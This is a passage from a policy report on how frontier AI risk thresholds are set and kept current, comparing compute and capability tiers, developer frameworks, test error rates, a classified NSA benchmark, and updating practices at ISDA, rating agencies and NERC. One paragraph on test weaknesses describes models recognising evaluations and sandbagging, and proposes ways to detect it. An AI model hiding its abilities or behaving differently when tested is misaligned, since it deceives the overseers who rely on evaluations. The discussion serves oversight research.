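*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for California's governor, compares thresholds based on the size of the company, the cost of building the model, the model's test results and the number of people who use it. It also considers when each figure becomes available, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can check it. Outside checks matter because an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and few showed any sign of complying.

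Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (word fragments), which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but well below the 10^26 threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) also sets 10^26 as the threshold for membership in its proposed self-regulatory organization, and estimates that only a handful of models on the market exceeded it.

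A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and data centre operators can check the figure. But compute is a poor guide to danger. A model that specialises in biology may need far less of it than a general chatbot. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work for longer on each one, which adds nothing to the training total. Distillation trains a small model on the output of a large one, and it is unclear how much of the large model's compute should count towards the small model's total. Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute should serve, if at all, as an easy first filter for finding models that need a closer look.

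Anthropic's June 2026 framework adds a financial test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft federal bill based on the framework.

The California report warned against ordinary measures of company size because they can include a huge established company that is only experimenting with AI and miss a small one with a powerful model, such as China's DeepSeek. Anthropic's version largely avoids the first problem because it counts only AI revenue and AI research. It could still miss a small company with a powerful model, since money is a better guide to what a developer can afford than to what its model can do. For example, a start-up might train a model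 with 2 × 10^26 operations while having almost no revenue and spending $300 million a year on research. The EU's rules would apply if it sold the model in Europe, and Thomas would make it a member of his SRO. California would treat it as a frontier developer but not impose the heavier duties that apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's framework would exempt it entirely, even if its model were as dangerous as Anthropic's own.

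The number of users indicates how widely a fault could cause damage. The EU can consider this number when a model falls below the compute threshold, for example if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in Europe. But nobody knows the number until after release, which is too late to impose duties on training. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, may never know it.

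Any fixed formula will miss some dangerous models, so most designs also allow case-by-case designation. Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model that the numerical criteria missed. Thomas would use designation for companies that had clearly organized themselves to escape the rules. He would have the supervisor control the membership threshold, because existing members could gain from changing it.

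The American government's action against Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 shows the danger of designating models without criteria. Transformer's commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, had apparently prompted the decision, and officials had no agreed threshold to apply. Because the government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell whether the motive was safety. A body that designates models individually would need to publish its criteria in advance and explain each decision.

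The most workable arrangement would be a quick examination of every model above a low compute threshold, and of any model below it that is individually designated. The heavier duties would then depend on what each model can do.

### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers sort their models with capability thresholds. Each threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. For example, a small group with basic training in biology might want to make a known pathogen but lack practical laboratory skill.

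The assessors then look for an indicator task, one that a model could do only if it could help the group past that obstacle. An example might be working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. The assessors could give one set of volunteers the model and another set only an internet search, then compare how well the two sets do the task. The difference in performance is called uplift.

No test covers the whole threat, so specialists have to judge from the results and other evidence whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer must put the required safeguards in place, which might include filters that block certain requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

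Stelling and colleagues describe a good threshold as an if-then rule that pairs a measurement indicating the level of risk with one indicating how well the safeguards work. A framework might state, for instance, that if the model doubles the volunteers' success rate, the filters must stop 99% of a set of test attacks. A developer that can't meet that standard should pause development or deployment until it can. Stelling and colleagues also want developers to explain why that level of protection is enough to make that level of risk tolerable.

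Indicator tasks can give a misleading picture of a model's risk. Assessors can't choose a task for a threat that nobody has thought of, and most of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues studied scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A single task could also make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, because the model's abilities may be uneven. For example, it could be excellent at diagnosing failed experiments but useless at the next step.

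### Three developers' levels compared

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, but they set them differently. The table paraphrases OpenAI's framework from April 2025, Anthropic's from February 2026 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. All three companies revise their frameworks often.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon | CB-1: gives people with a basic technical background significant help in making and using such weapons | Uplift level 1: helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
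| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a weapon without human help | CB-2: gives groups such as expert teams with moderate resources significant help towards damage far beyond past catastrophes | No separate level |
| Cyber attack | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities. Critical: does so against many well-defended critical systems without human help | No formal level | Uplift level 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

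The levels for known weapons are similar, but they can classify the same model differently. A model might be no use to novices but greatly help a trained team with a modest budget make a known pathogen. It would not reach OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1, which both concern people with only basic training. It would also not reach OpenAI's Critical or Anthropic's CB-2, because the weapon is neither new nor worse than past catastrophes. It could reach Google DeepMind's level, which depends on the group's resources, not its training.

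The levels for new weapons can also differ. If a model gave an expert team significant help with a new pathogen but left the team with hard problems to solve, it could reach CB-2 at Anthropic. OpenAI might keep it at High because the model helped the experts but did not enable them to succeed. The difference is clearer in cybersecurity. A model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities by itself would be High or Critical at OpenAI but have no formal level at Anthropic, although Anthropic does test for such abilities and restrict them.

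The frameworks also differ in the baseline they compare a model with. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, so its baseline stays fixed as AI improves. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers instead measure risk relative to what competitors already offer. Under that approach, one careless release raises the baseline for everyone, and each later model appears to add less risk than the one before, even as the total risk grows.

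None of the 12 developers scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, but if a developer hasn't said what chance of disaster it accepts, nobody can work out whether its threshold is set at the right level.

### The case for shared tiers

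A standard-setting body could replace these separate scales with one. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for doing so. The memo came out of a meeting at Oxford of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Some of its authors also belong to SaferAI and worked on the study of the 12 frameworks, so the two sources are not independent.

The memo proposes tiers based on expected harm, which combines a harm's likelihood with its severity. The tiers might be named "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and the response to each would be fixed in advance. In the memo's example, an 85% chance of a fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable.

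Many existing thresholds specify how severe a harm must be but not how likely. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government seek to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. As Baker Botts describe it, the bill does not define whether a "foreseeable" risk means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

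The best argument for common tiers is that the public bears the risk from all developers together. Suppose ten models each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Each developer could truthfully report that its model was in the acceptable tier, while the combined risk was above the level given as unacceptable in the memo's example. Only someone who could combine the developers' figures would notice, and the figures can be combined only if developers measure risk in the same way.

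Developers could share the same risk tiers but use different safeguards. The memo describes a "risk budget", under which a developer could choose any safeguards that brought its model down to the permitted level of risk. This would reward cheaper methods, but it needs good estimates of how much risk each safeguard removes. The alternative, a fixed list of safeguards for each tier, wastes some money but suits a period when those estimates are poor. Caputo and colleagues also think some measures, such as protecting a model from theft, may be worth requiring whatever they cost.

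Developers have reason to resist a common scale, since they have learned from trying different methods and a premature standard could lock in a bad one. The memo accepts that the science is too immature to identify the best approach. It also says that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, because companies would otherwise be choosing what risks to impose on everyone else. An industry-funded body could therefore write common definitions and tests with some authority, but it would have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

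### Why test results are weak evidence

A capability score measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and limits how many times it can try. The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A determined attacker might make thousands of attempts. Caputo and colleagues therefore treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

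Sampling error can also make a model's tier uncertain. A model that completes 30 out of 50 tasks scores 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 73%. If the threshold were 65%, the model could plausibly be on either side of it. The Oxford memo proposes a safety buffer that puts borderline models in the higher tier. The buffer should be wider where measurement is poorer and where the tier is more dangerous.

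More tasks and more attempts would reduce both errors, but not the error that arises when a model recognises a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written during a safety test that it thought it was being tested. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do worse on a dangerous task than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Assessors can check for this in two ways, though neither is conclusive. They can compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use, or train it briefly on the task and see whether its score rises by more than so little practice could explain.

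### What a test gets wrong among 100 models

Suppose a body has to assess 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. On average, it will flag 9 dangerous models and 4.5 safe ones, so about a third of the flagged models will be safe. It will clear about 86 models, one of which will be dangerous.

The body can catch more dangerous models by lowering the cut-off score, but this also produces more false alarms. How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the safe models average 50 and the dangerous ones about 79, the original test corresponds to a cut-off of about 66.

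| Cut-off score | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 66 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 63 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 56 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 24.7 |

Lowering the cut-off from 66 to 63 adds about 9 false alarms for each additional dangerous model caught, and lowering it again, from 63 to 56, adds about 39 for each. Whether the extra false alarms are worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If a false alarm means a month's delay and a miss could mean a deadly epidemic, 39 false alarms may be worth accepting. If the dangerous models could cause only modest damage, the body might reasonably prefer a cut-off of 66 or even 74. The test can't determine how to weigh the two errors, but any cut-off the body chooses implies a weighting, even if the body doesn't state it.

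The results also depend on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 of the 100 were dangerous, the original test would still raise about 5 false alarms, and roughly 85% of its flags would be wrong. Developers would call the test useless, although its accuracy hadn't changed.

A second examination can reduce both missed dangerous models and false alarms. The body could use the cheap test with a cut-off of 56 and send the 35 or so flagged models for a longer review. If the review recognised 95% of the dangerous models and cleared 90% of the safe ones, the two stages together would catch 9.4 dangerous models and leave 2.5 false alarms, which is better on both counts than the original test. This would require about 35 full reviews instead of none. The calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but a model that hides an ability from the test may also hide it from the reviewers.

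In practice, nobody would know that 10 of the models were dangerous, so nobody could calculate the 90% catch rate from past results. A body could estimate the rate by training some models to have a dangerous ability and conceal it, then counting how many the assessors found. Abilities hidden through deliberate training may be easier or harder to find than those a model conceals without it, but publishing this estimate would still be much better than publishing a cut-off with no error rate.

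### The government's classified threshold

The American government has already created one official class of AI model, but it relies on a classified benchmark that outsiders can't see. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), limits the benchmark to advanced cyber capabilities and calls any model above the threshold a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, the order's 30-day early access applies, and the developer can help the government choose which trusted partners receive the model next.

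The White House said on 3 August that the framework was ready. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The text was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covered as one of the unanswered questions.

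The framework is voluntary, but a law firm's summary on Mondaq suggests that participation may be nearly compulsory, because a developer that stays out risks reputational damage and national security scrutiny. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further, calling the framework voluntary "in name only". If these sources are right, the NSA's decision matters far more than the text of the order implies.

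The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A published benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect, and developers could tune their models to it, a problem Hassabis feared for his own standards body's tests. But the government could publish the number of models it has designated and the test's estimated error rates without revealing any questions. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company's engineers may not learn the details if they lack security clearance.

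A private standard-setting body likewise couldn't see the benchmark or the results unless the agencies chose to share them with cleared staff. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot obtain the clearances, which would rule out part of the field's workforce. The body couldn't check how often the NSA's test misses a dangerous model, or match its own cyber threshold to the secret one. It also couldn't designate a covered model under the order or overturn the director's decision, and it might not hear of a designation if the developer's confidentiality agreement forbade disclosure. The same model could then pass the body's public cyber test and fail the government's, and nobody would be free to explain the difference.

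The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure premises and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take up part of a short 30-day window, but it would give the classified test an independent check that an industry-funded body is poorly placed to provide.

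A private body would have more freedom in measuring biological weapons and loss-of-control risks, because the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. It could publish its thresholds and error rates there without contradicting a secret government list, although it would still need staff with security clearances for the most sensitive biological tests.

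## How thresholds are kept up to date

A standard-setting body bases each threshold on the evidence it has at the time, so the threshold becomes less accurate as conditions change. Existing bodies correct for this in four main ways. Some recalculate their figures on fixed dates, and others revise a model when its predictions fail. Rating agencies announce a new method and apply it to everything they have already rated. The electricity industry votes on new standards and sends them to a regulator for approval. The delay between the evidence and the rule taking effect ranges from about five months to nearly seven years.

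### Recalculating on fixed dates

When two banks trade derivatives without a clearing house, regulators usually require each to hand over initial margin. This is collateral that covers the losses the other might suffer while replacing the trades after a default. Banks with different models would disagree about the amount, so the industry shares the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM). The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade association, maintains the model.

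SIMM multiplies a portfolio's sensitivity to each market price by a risk weight, which represents a large ten-day move in that price. It then combines the results, allowing for the fact that some prices tend to move together. If a portfolio loses $10,000 for every hundredth of a percentage point that an interest rate rises, it would need $600,000 of margin at a risk weight of 60. If interest rates became more volatile and ISDA raised the weight to 75, the margin would rise to $750,000.

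For each update, ISDA refits the weights to market data up to a cut-off date, and the industry back-tests the model by comparing the margin it calculates with actual losses. The data include a period of stress as well as recent years, so that a calm period doesn't make the weights too low. In one 2023 version, the stress period came from the 2008 financial crisis, according to *ISDA SIMM*, a guide by the software company Clarus.

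ISDA (2025) used data up to 30 June for the version that took effect on 6 December 2025. The next version used data up to 31 December and took effect on 11 July 2026 (ISDA, 2026). Each version therefore took effect between five and six and a half months after its data ended. The December version's newest data were just over a year old when ISDA replaced it in July.

The half-yearly calendar is recent. Critics had faulted SIMM's performance in the turbulent markets of 2020, and in July 2023 ISDA made its first unscheduled update. Firms disliked the surprise, while regulators wanted more frequent and more predictable updates, according to *Why Isda ditched ‘off-cycle’ updates for Simm*. ISDA announced the fixed calendar that September, but the first version under it took effect 22 months later, in July 2025, even though the industry already had a shared model and new data every day.

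Supervisors also have to keep up with new versions. O'Malia (2025), in *Get Ready to Submit EU ISDA SIMM Applications*, told European firms that they had to apply for authorisation before the July 2025 version started. FX Markets' *Emir rule delay leaves Simm paperwork gathering dust* reported that the rules for validating the model did not yet exist. The European Banking Authority planned its first central decision on SIMM for the last quarter of 2026, according to ISDA's *Updated OTC Derivatives Compliance Calendar* (2026). By then three half-yearly versions had come into force. An AI body could avoid this problem if its supervisor approved the recalculation method in advance and checked individual updates afterwards.

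### Revising a model when back-tests fail

A clearing house back-tests its margin model every day. It compares the margin it held for each account with the loss on that account over the time needed to close the positions, and records a breach if the loss was larger. International standards require margin to cover at least 99% of such losses. Over 250 trading days, an accurate 99% model should produce two or three breaches per account.

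If losses exceed the margin much more often than expected, the clearing house's risk staff investigate whether the cause was bad luck, an unusual portfolio or a fault in the model. They can quickly demand extra margin from the affected accounts. A lasting change to the model takes longer because independent validators and a risk committee review it, and major changes usually need the supervisor's approval.

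Chance makes even daily results hard to interpret. Bank supervisors run a similar test on banks' trading models and treat five or more breaches in 250 days as a warning. A model that covers 99% of losses has about an 11% chance of triggering the warning, while one that covers only 98%, and so fails twice as often as it should, has about a 44% chance of not triggering it.

An AI body would have far fewer observations, but it could still commit to a review when its predictions fail. For example, it might put 20 models in its safer class and predict that outside testers will find a serious way around the safeguards of about 10% of them within a year. If the 10% figure were right and the models' results were independent, the testers would succeed with five or more models only about 4% of the time, so that outcome should lead the body to re-examine the boundary. The trigger would work only if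 the body decided in advance how hard the testers should try.

### Changing the method and re-rating everything

Rating agencies sometimes replace a method entirely. Under SEC rules, an agency's board must approve its methodologies. The agency must publish any material change, the reasons for it and the likelihood that it will change existing ratings. It must also apply the new method to existing ratings within a reasonable time. EU rules are more specific about timing. An agency must consult for a month on a proposed change. Once it adopts the change, it has six months to review the affected ratings, which it places under observation in the meantime.

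In 2011, before the current SEC rules, S&P overhauled its bank criteria, which changed many ratings at once. It requested comments in January and published the final criteria in November. Within three weeks it had applied them to 37 of the world's largest banks and downgraded 15. The downgrades came partly from S&P's new method, so an investor who read them purely as news about the banks would have been misled. Revisions can also take much longer. When S&P replaced its method for judging insurers' capital, its first draft drew strong objections and the process took nearly two years, from December 2021 to November 2023.

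If models were not re-rated, an AI developer could gain by releasing one just before a test became stricter, since the model would keep its old class. An AI standards body should therefore apply each new test to models already in service. It should also run the old and new methods side by side and publish which models change class and why. Clarus offers derivatives firms a similar comparison, using software that calculates their margin under both the current and the next version of SIMM before the switch.

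### Reacting too slowly or too sharply

Credit ratings tend to react too slowly to changing conditions, while margin models tend to react too quickly. Investors want ratings to be stable through ordinary ups and downs, so agencies wait for evidence that a change will last. The delay suits a pension fund that doesn't want to trade after every bad quarter, but it can leave a rating badly out of date, as happened with Enron.

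A margin model that follows the market closely reacts much faster, but it requires the most collateral when members can least afford it. At the start of the pandemic in March 2020, breaches became more common at clearing houses. As their models responded to the volatility, initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion, according to a later review by international regulators. A member that has to find cash in a falling market may sell assets, which pushes prices down further and can lead to another increase in margin, an effect economists call procyclicality.

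A floor on assumed volatility makes margin rise less sharply in a crisis. If a clearing house sets margin at 2.33 times daily volatility, which covers 99% of losses on a bell curve, a rise in volatility from 1% to 4% increases margin from 2.3% to 9.3% of a position's value. If the clearing house never assumes volatility below 1.5%, it charges 3.5% in calm markets, and margin rises less than threefold in the same crisis instead of fourfold. EU rules give clearing houses three ways to dampen the effect, all of which cost members more in calm times: a floor calculated from ten years of data, extra weight for periods of stress, or a 25% buffer that they can use up in a crisis.

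An AI body would risk reacting too slowly or too broadly. If it waited for several incidents before reclassifying a model, it would repeat the agencies' mistake. If it tightened every class after one incident, it might force developers to withdraw many models at once, including some that security teams were using to repair the damage. But stricter AI thresholds don't usually make the remaining models more dangerous, whereas higher margin requirements can directly worsen a financial crisis. The body should therefore be more willing than a clearing house to act quickly, as long as it can limit the action to models that share the fault.

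### Standards that the industry votes on

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the power grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure, which begins with a request that anyone can make. A committee elected by the industry and other interested groups decides whether to accept the request and invites comments for 30 days. A drafting team writes the standard and puts it out for 45 days of comment and a vote. The standard may need several more rounds to win enough support. Voters belong to ten segments, such as generators and large electricity users, and a weighting system keeps any one group from dominating. NERC's board must adopt the standard before FERC considers it.

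A recent cybersecurity standard, CIP-003-11, shows how long an update can take. It covers grid computer systems that NERC classes as low-impact because an attack on one would do little damage, though a coordinated attack on many could do much more. The dates come mainly from FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
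|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A NERC report identifies the danger of coordinated attacks | |
| December 2024 | NERC submits the standard to FERC | 26 months |
| September 2025 | FERC proposes to approve it | 9 months |
| March 2026 | FERC approves it | 6 months |
| July 2029 | The standard takes effect | 39 months |

The last date comes from Folkerth (2026), in *The Lighthouse*. The whole process will have taken six years and nine months, and defences based on a 2022 analysis will become compulsory in 2029. During its review, FERC asked whether NERC should study threats that had emerged since the report. One commenter warned that threat assessments quickly become obsolete, but FERC decided NERC's existing work was enough.

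Almost half the delay comes after approval. The standard applies to 1,673 organisations, and NERC's *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) says they need time to train staff, redesign networks and buy equipment. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and many changes to a threshold would require no new equipment. NERC allows less time for some changes of classification. Another of its standards divides control centres into low- and medium-impact classes at a score of 6,000. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations, that standard could take effect as little as three months after approval if the preceding version is already in force.

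Drafting can be even slower when the industry disagrees or has no deadline. In June 2020, a NERC committee endorsed a request to revise a standard for modelling power plants, according to Texas RE, one of NERC's regional bodies. NERC's board adopted the revision on 31 October 2025, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard MOD-026-2*. The last two comment periods and the final ballot took only ten weeks, just before FERC's deadline. FERC now often sets deadlines for NERC. Its *Order No. 912* (2025), for instance, allowed 18 months to submit new standards on supply-chain security.

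NERC tried to speed up its procedure in 2023 by shortening some comment periods and letting drafting teams skip the final vote when support was at least 85%. Its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) found no significant reduction in total development time. Shorter comment periods saved 45 days across all projects, and skipping one vote saved CIP-003-11 ten days. Another change, clarifying that NERC's standards committee could choose between a quick informal comment period and a formal one that required written replies, seems to have backfired. Of the requests recommended for informal comment, the committee chose the formal version for 19% before the change and 83% afterwards, losing about 105 working days of potential savings.

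The evaluation covered a short period, and some projects already used waivers to save time, but the results suggest that shortening individual steps saves little time when the main delay comes from repeated attempts to reach agreement. In 2024, after the normal process failed to produce a consensus, NERC's board twice used a special power that had gone unused for more than a decade to complete standards FERC had ordered.

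NERC's board accepted a larger reform in February 2026. It includes priority-setting twice a year and faster routes for urgent standards (MRO, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, 2026). It would also replace the large voting pool with about 24 members (Curry, *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?*). Some utilities fear that rushed standards will need correcting later. Meanwhile, NERC has postponed its ten-year reviews of existing standards until the reform is complete, which shows how easily a body can defer a scheduled review when missing the date has no consequences.

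### How far AI moves between reviews

Suppose that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. For an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, after t years:

compute needed = 10^26 × (1/3)^t

After two years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25. A developer could then build an equally capable model and remain well below a 10^26 threshold.

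The assumed rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Across that range, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations would take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations two years later. Researchers led by Hans Gundlach at MIT argued in 2025 that much of the gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If they are right, standard-setting bodies can't use a single rate of improvement to adjust a threshold accurately for models of every size.

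At the same time, developers are spending more on compute, so more models cross any fixed threshold. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering equally capable models, but raise it to cover only a few leading developers. No adjustment can do both, which strengthens the case for using compute only as a first filter.

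Models' capabilities can also change greatly between reviews. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and may have doubled about every four months in the most recent data. The table shows how much the length would grow over different review intervals at each rate.

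| Interval | Example | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Hassabis's initial schedule for revising tests | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | SIMM recalibration | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | An annual review | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | A two-year review | 64 times | 11 times |

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow from one hour to 64 hours over a two-year update cycle. If it doubled every three months, it would reach 256 hours. These figures don't include the delay between collecting evidence and putting a new threshold into force.

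The measurements are open to dispute. METR's tasks were mostly in software and related fields and were tidier than ordinary work. The tasks that models could complete reliably were much shorter than those they completed half the time. A suite of tasks also becomes a poor measure once models can complete nearly all of it. Above all, a model that can work on a task 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. The measurements are a reason to review thresholds often, but they can't determine where to set them.

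Some parts of a threshold need revising less often than others. The definition "gives a novice significant help in making a known biological weapon" describes the same danger however quickly models improve. The tests for that ability become outdated much sooner, as models learn to pass easy questions or testers find better ways to draw out what a model can do. A body could require a slow, public procedure for changing the definition and let its technical staff update the tests every few months.

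### Who can change the numbers

Bommasani and colleagues advised California to provide for changing the metric as well as its value. The EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. This process is much quicker than passing a new law, though one and a half doublings could occur during a six-month objection period alone at the four-month rate.

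California's law requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the legal definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment to change either definition.

Thomas would give the supervisor control of the membership threshold and let the SRO advise on it. The SRO would still write the detailed standards, and the supervisor could set a deadline for a new standard. A supervisor with few technical staff might be slow to act, so it should have to reply publicly to the SRO's advice within a fixed period.

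Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would have the government do more of the updating. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes rules for developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a capability test. The regulator would also update minimum safety standards, drawing on developers' practices, independent research and government examinations.

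The blueprint does not set the length of the cycle, but it includes a way to notice when the cycle is too slow. Every quarter, developers would report how much of their AI research they had automated, using auditable figures such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. They would have four business days to report a major change. Automated research could speed up progress in every risk area at once, so these reports could give the regulator warning before new models arrived. The reports could also trigger an early review, although ARI would use them mainly to inform the next cycle and to tighten reporting duties.

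### Expiry dates, emergencies and uneven votes

ARI's whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would make lawmakers judge whether the system had worked, but thresholds need review far more often to stay accurate. Individual thresholds could expire after a year unless the body reaffirmed or replaced them. Developers could benefit from delaying a replacement if the old duty disappeared on expiry, but they would have reason to help finish the review on time if a stricter temporary threshold took over.

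Scheduled reviews also can't deal with a danger that appears between them. ARI's proposal would let named senior officials order an immediate halt to the development or use of a model that risked severe harm. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent harm. An order for a single model is easier to justify quickly than a new threshold for all developers. This procedure would also offer more protection against arbitrary decisions than the government's restriction of Fable in June 2026 did.

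An AI body could adopt emergency thresholds too, as long as each one expired after a few months and the body had to consult before making it permanent. In 2023, NERC gave its board the power to order standards on urgent problems, but the board had not used it by the 2025 evaluation. SIMM's unscheduled update was unpopular even though it followed a recognised method. Both cases suggest that a body will hesitate to use emergency powers unless its rules define in advance what counts as an emergency.

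Voting rules can make it harder to loosen a threshold than to tighten it. For example, if a board had seven independent members and six from the industry, and tightening needed seven votes while loosening needed nine, the independent members could tighten a threshold alone, but the industry members would need three independent votes to loosen it. This rule would help the board resist gradual pressure from developers. It would also make it hard to relax a test that wrongly flagged safe models, so members might refuse to tighten a threshold when the evidence was uncertain.

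ARI fixes the level of protection and lets the technical requirements change. The regulator could relax a requirement when better safety methods made it unnecessary, but it could not accept a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle. This is sensible, but it depends on measuring the margin, which nobody can yet do well for the most severe risks. A simpler version would let a small majority of the board correct a documented error in a test and require a larger majority to accept more risk. An outside reviewer would have to decide which kind of change the board was making, because its members could describe almost any relaxation as a correction.

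### When developers revise their own frameworks

Frontier developers already revise their own thresholds without votes or outside approval, sometimes when it was convenient for them. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in those protections so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk. Even with those conditions, one developer's low standard could give others a reason to lower theirs.

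These changes, together with the weakened promises to pause that the AI Safety Index recorded, are evidence of drift, but they don't prove that every revision is self-serving. Companies wrote their first frameworks before they had much experience of testing or securing such models, and some early commitments may have been impractical. Developers have also added protections. For example, Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision introduced a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Outsiders need to see whether a company changed a rule because of new evidence about the risk or because its next model was about to fall short of the old rule.

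California's law helps by requiring large frontier developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, but it doesn't require them to show how their current models would fare under the old and new versions. A standard-setting body could require that comparison before a change takes effect, and bar developers from applying a weaker threshold to a model they have already begun testing.

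## How clearing houses admit, monitor and expel members

A clearing house has to pay if one of its members fails, so it can't be lax about their standards. A developer that loosens its own threshold before a release, by contrast, leaves most of the added risk to other people.

### Why a clearing house has to vet its members

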